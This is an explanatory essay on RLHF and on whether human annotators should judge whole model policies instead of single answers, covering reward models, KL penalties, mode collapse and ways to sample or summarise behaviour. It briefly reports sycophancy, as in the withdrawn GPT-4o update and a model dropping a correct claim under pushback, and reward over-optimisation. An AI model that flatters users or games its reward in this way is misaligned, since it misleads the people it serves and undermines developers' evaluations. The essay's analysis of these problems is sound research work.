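# Should annotators judge whole policies instead of individual outputs?

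## What annotators judge today, and what judging a policy would mean

Developers of AI language models use human judgments to shape how those models behave. Usually, an annotator reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. (An annotator is anyone whose judgment a developer uses for this purpose, such as a paid rater, an expert tester or sometimes an ordinary user.) Developers collect thousands of these judgments and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Nobody in this process judges what machine-learning researchers call the model's policy, which is its whole pattern of behaviour across all the prompts it might receive and all the answers it might give. People can judge policies too, or at least larger samples of them than a single answer.

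### From a click to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the standard method, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt reply tells the user to run through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one says the panic is normal and suggests doing one practice run, choosing one or two points the audience should remember, and then resting. Suppose an annotator reads both and clicks on the warmer one.

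That click can leave out part of what the annotator thought. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, the book's chapter on collecting such judgments, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that allowed no ties. Anthropic's researchers still reduced the eight-point ratings to a winner and a loser before training on them. When both replies are wrong, the annotator picks the less wrong one, and a view that neither reply expresses cannot win, as the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

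Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these clicks to change a model. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, the company first trained a language model on written examples so that it answered questions instead of just continuing the text. Annotators then compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained another model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 prompts to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

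A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for each answer. To get from rewards to choices, developers use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If the reward model gives the warm reply a reward of 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, it predicts that about 73 annotators in 100 would pick the warm reply, since exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)) ≈ 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) ≈ 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator picked the warm reply and 1.31 if they picked the blunt one. "Learning human preferences" here means only adjusting the reward model to reduce these losses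 over the whole dataset.

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%, so comparing two replies cannot show whether both were good or both were bad.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trace the Bradley-Terry formula to the matching of players in games, and ask why it should also work for answers when annotators compare so few of the possible pairs. In a tournament, the formula gives a strength to each player, who brings a whole style of play to every match, whereas in RLHF it gives a strength to a single answer, which an annotator may see only once.

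Once the reward model has been trained, the next stage doesn't need the annotators. The language model generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process for ChatGPT, but with several reward signals instead of one. These include whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and OpenAI decides how much weight each gets.

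A reward model is only a stand-in for people, however, and hard training against it tends to turn up answers that score well without being any better. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero if they haven't changed. β is a number the developer picks to set the strength of the penalty. To compute KL for a prompt, we divide each answer's new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each answer by its new probability. If the starting model gives the warm and the blunt reply half the time each, and the new model gives them 90% and 10% of the time, KL is 0.9 × ln(1.8)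 + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37.

Lambert derives an exact solution to this objective. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the warm reply has a reward of 1.5, the other has 0.5, and both start out equally likely, the ideal trained model gives the warm reply 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.25. Annotators ranked the two replies but did not choose these percentages, which follow from the reward gap, the starting model and the developer's choice of β. If two answers earn equal rewards, their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the starting model.

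Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model by rearranging that solution to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Developers put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the annotators' pairs.

By 2026 RLHF had become one of several training stages. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. AI models now do much of the comparing. Most of the popular public datasets for DPO-style training contain verdicts from a strong model, and Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI verdicts in the latest commercial models is unknown. Like human annotators, these AI judges compare answers to a given prompt rather than whole policies.

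### What a policy is

Lambert defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so its policy is the probability of each possible answer to every possible prompt. Nobody could write that out in full, so anyone who judges a policy has to judge a sample of its answers or some of its effects in the world.

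Two policies can differ enormously even when every comparison between their individual answers is a tie. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the example of a request for a random digit from 0 to 9. Suppose one model always answers 7 and another gives each digit a tenth of the time. An annotator who sees one answer from each model has no reason to prefer either, whatever the digits are. If the annotator sees twenty answers from each, the difference is plain, because a model that picks digits uniformly would produce twenty sevens only about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

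Collecting more judgments of the same kind does not help. Researchers often compare policies by averaging judgments about pairs of outputs. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) defines the quality of one policy against another as the probability that a rater prefers its answer, averaged over prompts. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) estimates a similar figure for models that summarise text, using 2,000 samples and Google's PaLM 2 in place of a human rater. By this measure the two digit models each score 50%, whether after two thousand comparisons or two million.

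In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), four language models compared text samples in pairs, and their choices determined each text generator's rating on the Elo scale used in chess. Nine people made similar comparisons as a check, and one of the AI judges agreed with them fairly well on the ranking of the generators. The paper accepts suitable AI judges as a proxy for the quality of individual samples, provided that separate tests measure the samples' diversity.

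### From one answer to a whole deployment

Preferences were not always collected on single answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. That field used comparisons of whole trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) as well as individual actions. Paul Christiano and colleagues also used preferences between trajectories when they applied the idea to Atari games in 2017. The standard set-up for chat models is simpler, because one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode and the next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer.

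The next larger unit an annotator can judge is a conversation. In Anthropic's early interface, the annotator talked with the model, chose between two replies, and could also rate the conversation overall. Lambert notes that developers normally collect a preference only on the final reply. Someone who reads the full exchange can notice things that may not be visible in the last reply, such as the model dropping a correct claim as soon as the user objected.

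A set of outputs may contain many answers to one prompt, as in the digits example, or answers to many different prompts. The judge evaluates the set as a whole, much as an investor evaluates a portfolio, and may reject it even if each item is acceptable on its own.

A user's experience over weeks is a wider unit still. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or of their interests. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that pleases a user at first may annoy or harm them by the end of the month, and a thumbs-up given on the first day can't reflect that later effect.

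The largest unit an annotator could judge is a whole deployment, meaning everything a model does for all its users. Some facts can be seen only at this scale. No single transcript could have shown how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI described after the withdrawal as one of its biggest lessons.

### Three ways to judge a policy, and two uses for the verdict

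People can judge a collection of outputs directly. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of five ideas for improving urban transport. One covers more frequent buses and trains, bike-sharing, car-free zones and better streets for pedestrians. The other is mostly about technology and traffic management, including smart parking meters and dynamic tolls. Each idea is sensible enough on its own, and a judge who prefers breadth can express that preference only by comparing the lists.

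Developers can also run a deployment trial, or A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a model and compares the results. OpenAI does this with a small number of users before a launch, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Some of these are judgments of single answers, but the company combines them to decide on a version of the model.

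Or they can look at retention, the share of users who still use a product, or return to it, after a stated time. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a 2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, covers a candidate version of ChatGPT that staff called HH. In the Khaleej Times reprint, four employees said that users in the trial preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The users who came back had in effect chosen a policy, though no one had asked them to judge one. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that engagement is not necessarily endorsement.

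A developer can use such a verdict to train a model, which changes the model's parameters, or to choose between finished models. Training applies far more optimisation pressure, meaning that it pushes the model much harder towards whatever scores well, because the algorithm makes many small changes and keeps following the score. A choice between finished models is limited to the available candidates, of which there were a handful in HH's case. The same data can serve both purposes. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training, and its A/B tests also measured thumbs. An A/B test that measures thumbs is a weak check on a model that was trained to score well on them.

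Companies already act on judgments of something larger than a single answer, but it is less clear what they gain from them. People judging a larger unit may be able to express preferences that they can't express by choosing between two answers. It matters which preferences those are and whether people can state them reliably. Such judgments also provide less detail. When a user gives up after three weeks and two hundred answers, the developer can't tell from that decision which answers were to blame. Researchers call working this out the problem of credit assignment. The judgments could also be gamed. Training might favour behaviour that charms people for a month instead of for one reply. The developer chooses which sample annotators see and when a trial ends, and users or annotators with a shared interest can vote together. Judging larger units might expose such gaming or make it easier.

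## What judgments of single outputs cannot express

Suppose a developer wants a model to act as a fair coin, answering heads half the time when users ask for heads or tails. An annotator who judges one answer at a time can't express this preference, because neither "heads" nor "tails" is a bad answer. More annotators or more careful ones wouldn't help, because if both answers score equally, a model that always answers heads gets the same average score as one that answers heads half the time. Averaging scores causes the same problem for other things people want from a model, such as variety in its stories and even-handedness in its politics.

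### Why an average score can't ask for a fair coin

In standard training each answer y to a prompt x has a fixed score r(x, y), and a policy is worth the average score of its answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write this objective as a sum over outcomes of probability times reward. If a model says heads with probability p, the value of its policy is

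V(p) = p·r(H) + (1 − p)·r(T) = r(T) + p·(r(H) − r(T))

This is a straight line in p. If heads and tails have different scores, the best policy always says the one that scores higher. If they tie, every p is equally good, including zero. No pair of scores makes p = ½ the only best choice. A judge who wants a fair coin needs a score for the policy that peaks there, something like −(p − ½)², and no average of one score for heads and another for tails has that shape.

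If each output is scored on its own, a fair coin's average score is halfway between those of "always heads" and "always tails", so it can't beat both. Likewise, a model that picks digits uniformly at random has the average score of ten models that each repeat a single digit, so at least one of those must score at least as well.

A tie might seem harmless if training left the model where it started. Sinha and colleagues study an idealised form of training that follows the slope of the average score exactly. They define an outcome's advantage a as its reward minus the policy's current average, and show that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

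pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

Suppose two good answers score 1 and start at 50% and 30%, while a bad answer scores 0 and starts at 20%. The average score is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2, and the rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. As the model learns to avoid the bad answer, the more common good answer becomes even more likely relative to the other. Sinha and colleagues argue that tied rewards don't prevent this, which is right when there is also a worse answer. When every answer ties, as with the coin, all the advantages are zero and the formula gives no drift, so only chance in the sampling would move the model.

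Adding the usual KL penalty, with strength β, doesn't produce a fair coin either. If the model starts at 90% heads and both sides score r, the best policy has

p = 0.9·exp(r/β) / (0.9·exp(r/β) + 0.1·exp(r/β)) = 0.9

The exponentials cancel, so the model stays at 90% whatever β is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that weakening the penalty doesn't make rare answers more likely relative to common ones with the same score.

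At best, then, the penalty preserves whatever variety the starting model had. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with a strong penalty on the PantryPlan task ended with a diversity score of 0.93, close to its initial 0.91. But the same penalty hurt performance on a mathematical task, where the model found a correct solution within eight tries only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions from earlier in training.

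With the penalty in place, some scores would produce a fair coin, but annotators would have no reason to give them. If the starting model answers heads 90% of the time and β = 1, tails needs a score ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than heads. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would have to choose tails nine times in ten to create that gap, although they like both answers equally. A different starting model or β would require a different rate.

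GX-Chen and colleagues compute this kind of correction automatically, by raising the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the model currently produces that outcome, which pushes the model towards producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. When the rewards are tied, this does give a fair coin. Both methods make an answer's reward depend on how probable the answer is, which an annotator can't tell by reading it.

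### When scores for single answers are enough

Utility theory gives an exact condition for when scores are enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the four axioms behind a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences between probability distributions over outcomes obey all four, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the distribution with the higher average. Three of the axioms cause little trouble here. They require that the person can compare any two distributions, even if only to call them equally good, that the preferences don't form a cycle, and that for any three ranked distributions, some mix of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

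The fourth axiom, independence, is the one that matters for the coin. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and someone offers you a choice between two coins with the same weighting. Both win you chocolate on tails. On heads, one wins you an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires you to prefer the apple coin, whatever the weighting, because both coins give the same prize on tails.

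The judge who wants a fair coin violates this axiom. The judge likes "always heads" and "always tails" equally. If each is mixed half and half with "always tails", the first becomes a fair coin and the second is still "always tails". Independence requires the judge to like these two mixtures equally, but the judge prefers the fair coin.

That preference can be reasonable. The fruit example is persuasive because the coin is flipped only once, so you get a single outcome. A deployed model may answer the same question thousands of times, so its probabilities become proportions and all the outcomes occur. Someone may then want a mix of outcomes, just as someone who would choose an apple over a banana may still want both in a fruit bowl.

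Limits on rates also break independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, and the following is a concrete version. Suppose a developer wants the most useful model that gives risky answers at most 5% of the time. Model A never gives risky answers and scores 5 for usefulness, while model B gives them 8% of the time and scores 9. The developer prefers A, because B is over the limit. Now suppose A already handles half the traffic and the developer must pick a model for the other half. Adding more of A leaves average usefulness at 5, whereas adding B raises it to 7 with only 4% risky answers, so the developer now prefers B.

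Where independence does hold, judgments of single answers are in principle enough to evaluate a policy. A made-up citation is equally bad whatever the model tells other people, so a developer can give it a low score and minimise the average damage. The scores must still reflect how much better or worse one answer is than another. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, these differences come from choices between gambles, which show, for example, how much risk of a made-up citation someone would accept in return for clearer prose. RLHF instead infers them from how often annotators prefer one answer to another. If almost everyone prefers the answer without a typo, the reward model learns a large difference in score for a trivial fault.

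### Policies that no reward can single out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer could convey to a learning agent through Markov rewards, which depend on the agent's latest step and not on its earlier history. They defined three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

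One of their examples has two states, with the same two actions available in each. The designer accepts a policy if and only if it takes different actions in the two states. To make both acceptable policies optimal, the rewards must make the two actions equally good in each state, but then taking the same action in both states is also optimal. For a similar reason, rewards cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" for an agent on a grid.

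The same difficulty arises with chat models. Suppose one user asks for a campaign speech for a left-wing party and another asks for one for a right-wing party. A developer may accept a model that writes both speeches or one that declines both, but not one that helps only one side. Scoring each output separately gives four scores, one for writing and one for declining each speech. The two even-handed policies together use each score once, as do the two one-sided policies, so both pairs have the same total. The scores therefore can't rank both even-handed policies above both one-sided ones. If the developer wants the model to write every speech, high scores for writing are enough.

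Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take a task and a description of its environment, then either return a suitable reward or report that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each of them would visit each state, counting later visits for less. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. Then it searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same total and the others a lower one. This search is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

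They tried the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The algorithm needs a complete description of a small environment, so it isn't a practical test for a chatbot, but the results show that sets with no matching reward aren't confined to a few contrived examples.

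Bowling and colleagues discuss a reply by Abel and others, who suggested describing the state more fully in follow-up work in 2022. If the second state includes the agent's first action, a reward can favour a different second action, which solves the two-state example. The same solution works for the campaign speeches if one person scores both responses together.

A richer state only partly solves the coin problem. If a model makes ten flips in one reply, it can see its earlier flips, and a reward that favours whichever side is behind will produce about half heads. But a model could earn that reward by alternating heads and tails every time, which wouldn't be random. Scoring the list as a whole has a similar problem, because a model can maximise its score by always repeating one top-scoring list.

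The repair fails altogether when ten users ask for one flip each in separate conversations. The model has no access to its other answers and every conversation begins in the same state, so the value of the policy is a straight line again. To fix this, the state would have to include what the model told everyone else. Whoever assigns the score would also need to see those answers, and would then be judging a collection of answers rather than a single one.

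Experiments with real models show that a record of earlier answers helps only partly. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When a reply had to contain two answers, the first favored one option too often and the second tended to compensate. This brought the average closer to the target, but the results were too regular. In lists of ten with a 15% chance of "1" for each answer, most of the five models tested nearly always produced exactly one "1", although random draws would sometimes produce three or four.

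Some ways of stating an objective are more expressive than Markov rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 of them by which rankings of policies they can represent, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They concluded that none was both dominant in expressive power and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They also point out that many methods for learning rewards from people assume a Markov reward. However, Abel and colleagues cite a finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that the rewards people give a learning agent tend to depend on its entire policy.

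### What a judge has to see

Much of what developers care about is visible in a single answer. A reader with the right knowledge can spot a wrong date, a dangerous dose or an insult without seeing the model's other answers.

An annotator needs at least two answers to judge whether a model treats people equally. A polite refusal to write a joke about one politician looks fine until the annotator sees the joke the model wrote about that politician's opponent. The two answers respond to different prompts, so annotators won't see the difference in the usual comparison between two answers to one prompt either.

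Variety, demographic balance and refusal rates are visible only across many answers. One story about a male surgeon is fine, but a reader would need dozens of stories to learn that the model's surgeons are always men.

However, scores can capture some properties that no single answer reveals. Suppose a developer wants fewer mistaken refusals. One transcript doesn't show the rate, but annotators can mark down each mistaken refusal, so the average score rises as the rate falls. Scores work less well when the developer wants a particular rate or a balance between rates, such as women as half the surgeons in the model's stories, or equal refusal rates for questions about two religions.

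Rare harms are a good test of this distinction, because it is tempting to think that only a judgment of the whole policy could catch them. If a harmful answer has probability ε, the policy's value is

(1 − ε)·r(safe) + ε·r(harmful)

This always rises as ε falls if the harmful answer has the lower score. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and a score gap of 5, the best policy cuts the odds of the harmful answer by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. A harm that started at one in 1,000 would fall to about one in 148,000.

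Annotators can score a harmful answer only if it appears in the sample. With one answer to each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last training stage, a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear about 31 times, but one that occurs once in 100,000 would have only a 27% chance of appearing at all. Testers can improve those odds by searching for bad answers or writing examples themselves, and annotators can then judge each one as usual. A similar search would not find a bad answer in a story collection where every surgeon is a man, because no individual story is bad.

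### How models do when asked for a distribution

Models often fail to produce a distribution even when the prompt states it exactly. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. They asked for 1,000 numbers both in one reply and through 1,000 separate requests, then ran a statistical test of whether the numbers fit the distribution. When all the numbers came in one reply, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best for 40%. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed for none.

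The failures carried over to ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues told six of the models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time. They also told the models to describe people in coats, matching census proportions for gender and ethnicity and using seven coat colours equally often. Each description could pass on its own, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, GPT-4o described no Hispanic people against a target of 20%, and Llama 4 described women 97% of the time.

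When Yang and Zhang asked models for a single answer that should be "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. All eight models they tested switched abruptly from "0" to "1" as the requested probability of "1" passed 50%. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum, which makes sampling more random, changed almost nothing. In a genetics problem, five models worked out that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, and then almost never chose it.

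A grader who scores one answer at a time could produce exactly this switch. Suppose the grader draws a reference answer that is "1" 49% of the time and awards a point for a match. A model that says "1" with probability q earns, on average,

0.49q + 0.51(1 − q) = 0.51 − 0.02q

which is highest at q = 0. Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer encouraged the behaviour, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a similar failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. On prompts that called for a uniform choice, over 94% of calls returned the same option, and for some prompts the model's internal preference for it amounted to odds of more than a million to one.

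Models can avoid part of the problem by running code. Yang and Zhang found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right proportions when told to use code. But a model writing a story is unlikely to run a random-number generator before choosing a surgeon's gender, and a user reading one story has no reason to ask it to.

### Annotators' taste for the typical

So far the annotators have been neutral between equally good answers. In practice they lean towards familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and measured it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Then they checked whether raters found an answer more helpful when a base model, one that hasn't yet had this kind of training, considered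 its text more probable. They modelled the reward as

r = r_true + α·log(starting probability)

where α measures the bias. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both estimates were clearly above zero.

Putting this reward into the solution for KL-penalised training raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β whenever the true scores tie. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, the coin that starts at 90% heads moves to 97%. With β = 0.1, only about one answer in 2.5 million is tails. These figures only illustrate the formula, since Zhang and colleagues estimated α on average probabilities per word fragment and on one rating scale. Still, a slight preference in each comparison can remove almost all variety, which the annotators never chose to do.

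Zhang and colleagues found that a model can still produce much of the variety after training. They prompted the model for several answers, with a probability for each, instead of one. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. The probabilities may not be important to this gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method performs about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Both prompts have the model produce a set, so each answer can depend on the ones already given.

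Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes a model's outputs less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that attributes the loss to training on preferences. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test drew answers that all meant the same thing. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a comparison in which some models lost most variety earlier, while learning from example answers. They also cite an experiment in which RLHF made summaries less diverse but did not meaningfully change diversity in instruction following.

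Skobelev and colleagues' experiments show that low variety isn't inevitable. They measure the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. For a fair coin this is 0.5, and for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time it is 0.82, or 1.64 times as high. On survey questions, matches from three of their four models were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely as matches between human answers at the start. After enough training on real survey responses, this ratio came close to 1 for all four models. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and training corrected that too.

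Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model directly on the percentages of Americans who gave each answer to opinion questions. On questions it hadn't trained on, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. One side effect was that a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* could no longer write creatively.

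This kind of training needs a table of target percentages. Pollsters can supply one for opinion questions, but nobody has one for the right mix of jokes, plots or advice. To find out what mix people want, a developer would have to show them collections of outputs and ask.

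## Showing people a whole policy, and how their verdicts change

Nobody can read a whole policy, so a developer who wants people to judge one must decide what to show them. The simplest choice is a random sample of the model's outputs. The developer can also pick outputs that seem especially informative, summarize how the model behaves, or provide the rules the model is meant to follow. People could reach different verdicts on the same model depending on which of these they see. How much they judge at once may matter too. Most of the evidence on that comes from psychology experiments in which people chose snacks, medical treatments and job candidates.

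### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, and a judge reads n randomly chosen answers. The chance that none of them is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean sample would be a surprising piece of luck, so a judge who sees one can rule out high values of p. By the usual convention, the judge rules out any value that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

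p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean answers, the judge can rule out a failure rate above about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers. At a minute per answer, that is 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Even then, a model that answers a million prompts a day might give almost 100 harmful answers a day. If the judge finds one harmful answer in a sample of n answers, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 answers.

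Common patterns show up much sooner. If half the surgeons in a model's stories were women, a judge who read twenty stories would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding that every surgeon was a man. Measuring a proportion takes more reading than noticing that something is missing. When the true share is half, the share in a sample of 100 stories will usually fall between 40% and 60%, and in a sample of 1,000 between 47% and 53%.

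These calculations apply only to the kinds of prompts in the sample. If the prompts are all in English, the judge learns nothing about how the model answers in Welsh. The calculations also assume that the judge recognises every failure, which is unlikely when the failures are subtle mistakes in code or medical advice.

Random samples are an inefficient way to compare two similar models. If the models behave differently on 1% of prompts, there is a 37% chance that 100 random prompts will include none of them. Even when the sample includes one, the judge spends nearly all their time reading answers that don't help them choose between the models.

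### Choosing which behaviour to show

Researchers who study game-playing and driving agents have looked for more useful samples. In 2018 Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks the situations in which an agent's choice of action matters most. It relies on Q-values. An action's Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used a version that scores each situation s as

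importance(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

Their example is a car reaching its motorway exit. Missing the exit means a long detour, so taking it might have a Q-value of 90 and staying on the motorway 40, for a score of 50. On an empty stretch, staying in lane might be worth 90 and changing lanes 89, for a score of 1. HIGHLIGHTS shows a short video clip around each of the highest-scoring situations.

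Such clips can make two different agents look alike. Two competent drivers will both take the exit, so their clips will look much the same even if one driver tailgates for the rest of the journey.

Amitai and Amir's own algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for situations in which two agents would act differently. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm works out what the other agent would do in the leader's place. When their choices differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps while the algorithm records where it ends up. The algorithm then rewinds to the point of disagreement and follows the leader again. After ten games, the agents swap roles and the process repeats, because the leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

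Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. To find the ones with consequences, the algorithm rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The value V of a situation is the sum of the two agents' highest Q-values there, and the importance of a disagreement is

|V(where the leader ends up) − V(where the other agent ends up)|

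Suppose the two agents value the leader's final position at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other agent's final position at 0.3 and 0.2. The importance of their disagreement is the difference between the summed values, 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. It is zero for the two cars that end up in the same place. The algorithm picks the five most important disagreements that don't overlap too much, and the viewer watches both agents on screen at once.

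Amitai and Amir tested the two methods on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They trained three agents, whose average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000, and recruited 74 people online. They randomly assigned each person to watch clips from either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS. For each of the three pairs of agents, participants picked the better one, and they earned a ten-cent bonus for every correct answer.

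People who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips did significantly better on all three pairs, and the evidence was strongest for the two pairs that included the best agent. Many people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect they got that idea from a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs. The HIGHLIGHTS group was not significantly less confident in its answers than the DISAGREEMENTS group. Some of the DISAGREEMENTS group's advantage may have come from watching both agents side by side, which the HIGHLIGHTS group could not do.

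The second study gave more mixed results. Amitai and Amir showed 45 people clips from both methods, this time of cars on a busy motorway, and asked which car cared more about a particular goal, such as keeping its distance. The rewards used in training determined the correct answers. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. It did worse on one question in the other comparison, though not significantly. In that comparison, a car trained to keep clear of the vehicle in front had an empty lane in the clips, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate. With only five clips, an unlucky selection can mislead viewers under either method.

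Clips of this kind can't replace a random sample. Five dramatic disagreements don't show whether two agents differ once an hour or once a year, and the 3/n rule no longer applies. DISAGREEMENTS also never shows a mistake that both agents make. Whoever picks the clips also gains some influence over the verdict.

The best examples to show also depend on how viewers generalise from them. Someone who sees a chat model refuse to help with malware might infer that the model is cautious and expect it to refuse risky medical questions too, or might expect refusals only for similar requests about software. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) built one algorithm that chooses examples for viewers who work out the agent's goals and predict its actions from them, and another for viewers who expect the agent to repeat what it did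 in similar situations.

Lage and colleagues tested how well simulated viewers could predict an agent's actions from examples in a grid world, Pac-Man and HIV treatment. The viewers usually predicted best from examples chosen to suit the way they generalised. The researchers then asked 147 people to predict what an agent would do in situations they hadn't seen. People generalised differently in different settings, and matching the examples to the way they generalised helped in some cases. A developer therefore can't assume that one set of examples will give every judge the same idea of a model.

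### Describing a policy in words

These methods don't transfer easily to chat models. DISAGREEMENTS counts any difference in action, but two chat models word almost every answer differently, so almost every prompt would count as a disagreement. The developer needs a way to separate differences in wording from differences that people care about. Chat models also don't normally have Q-values, although a reward model's scores might work instead.

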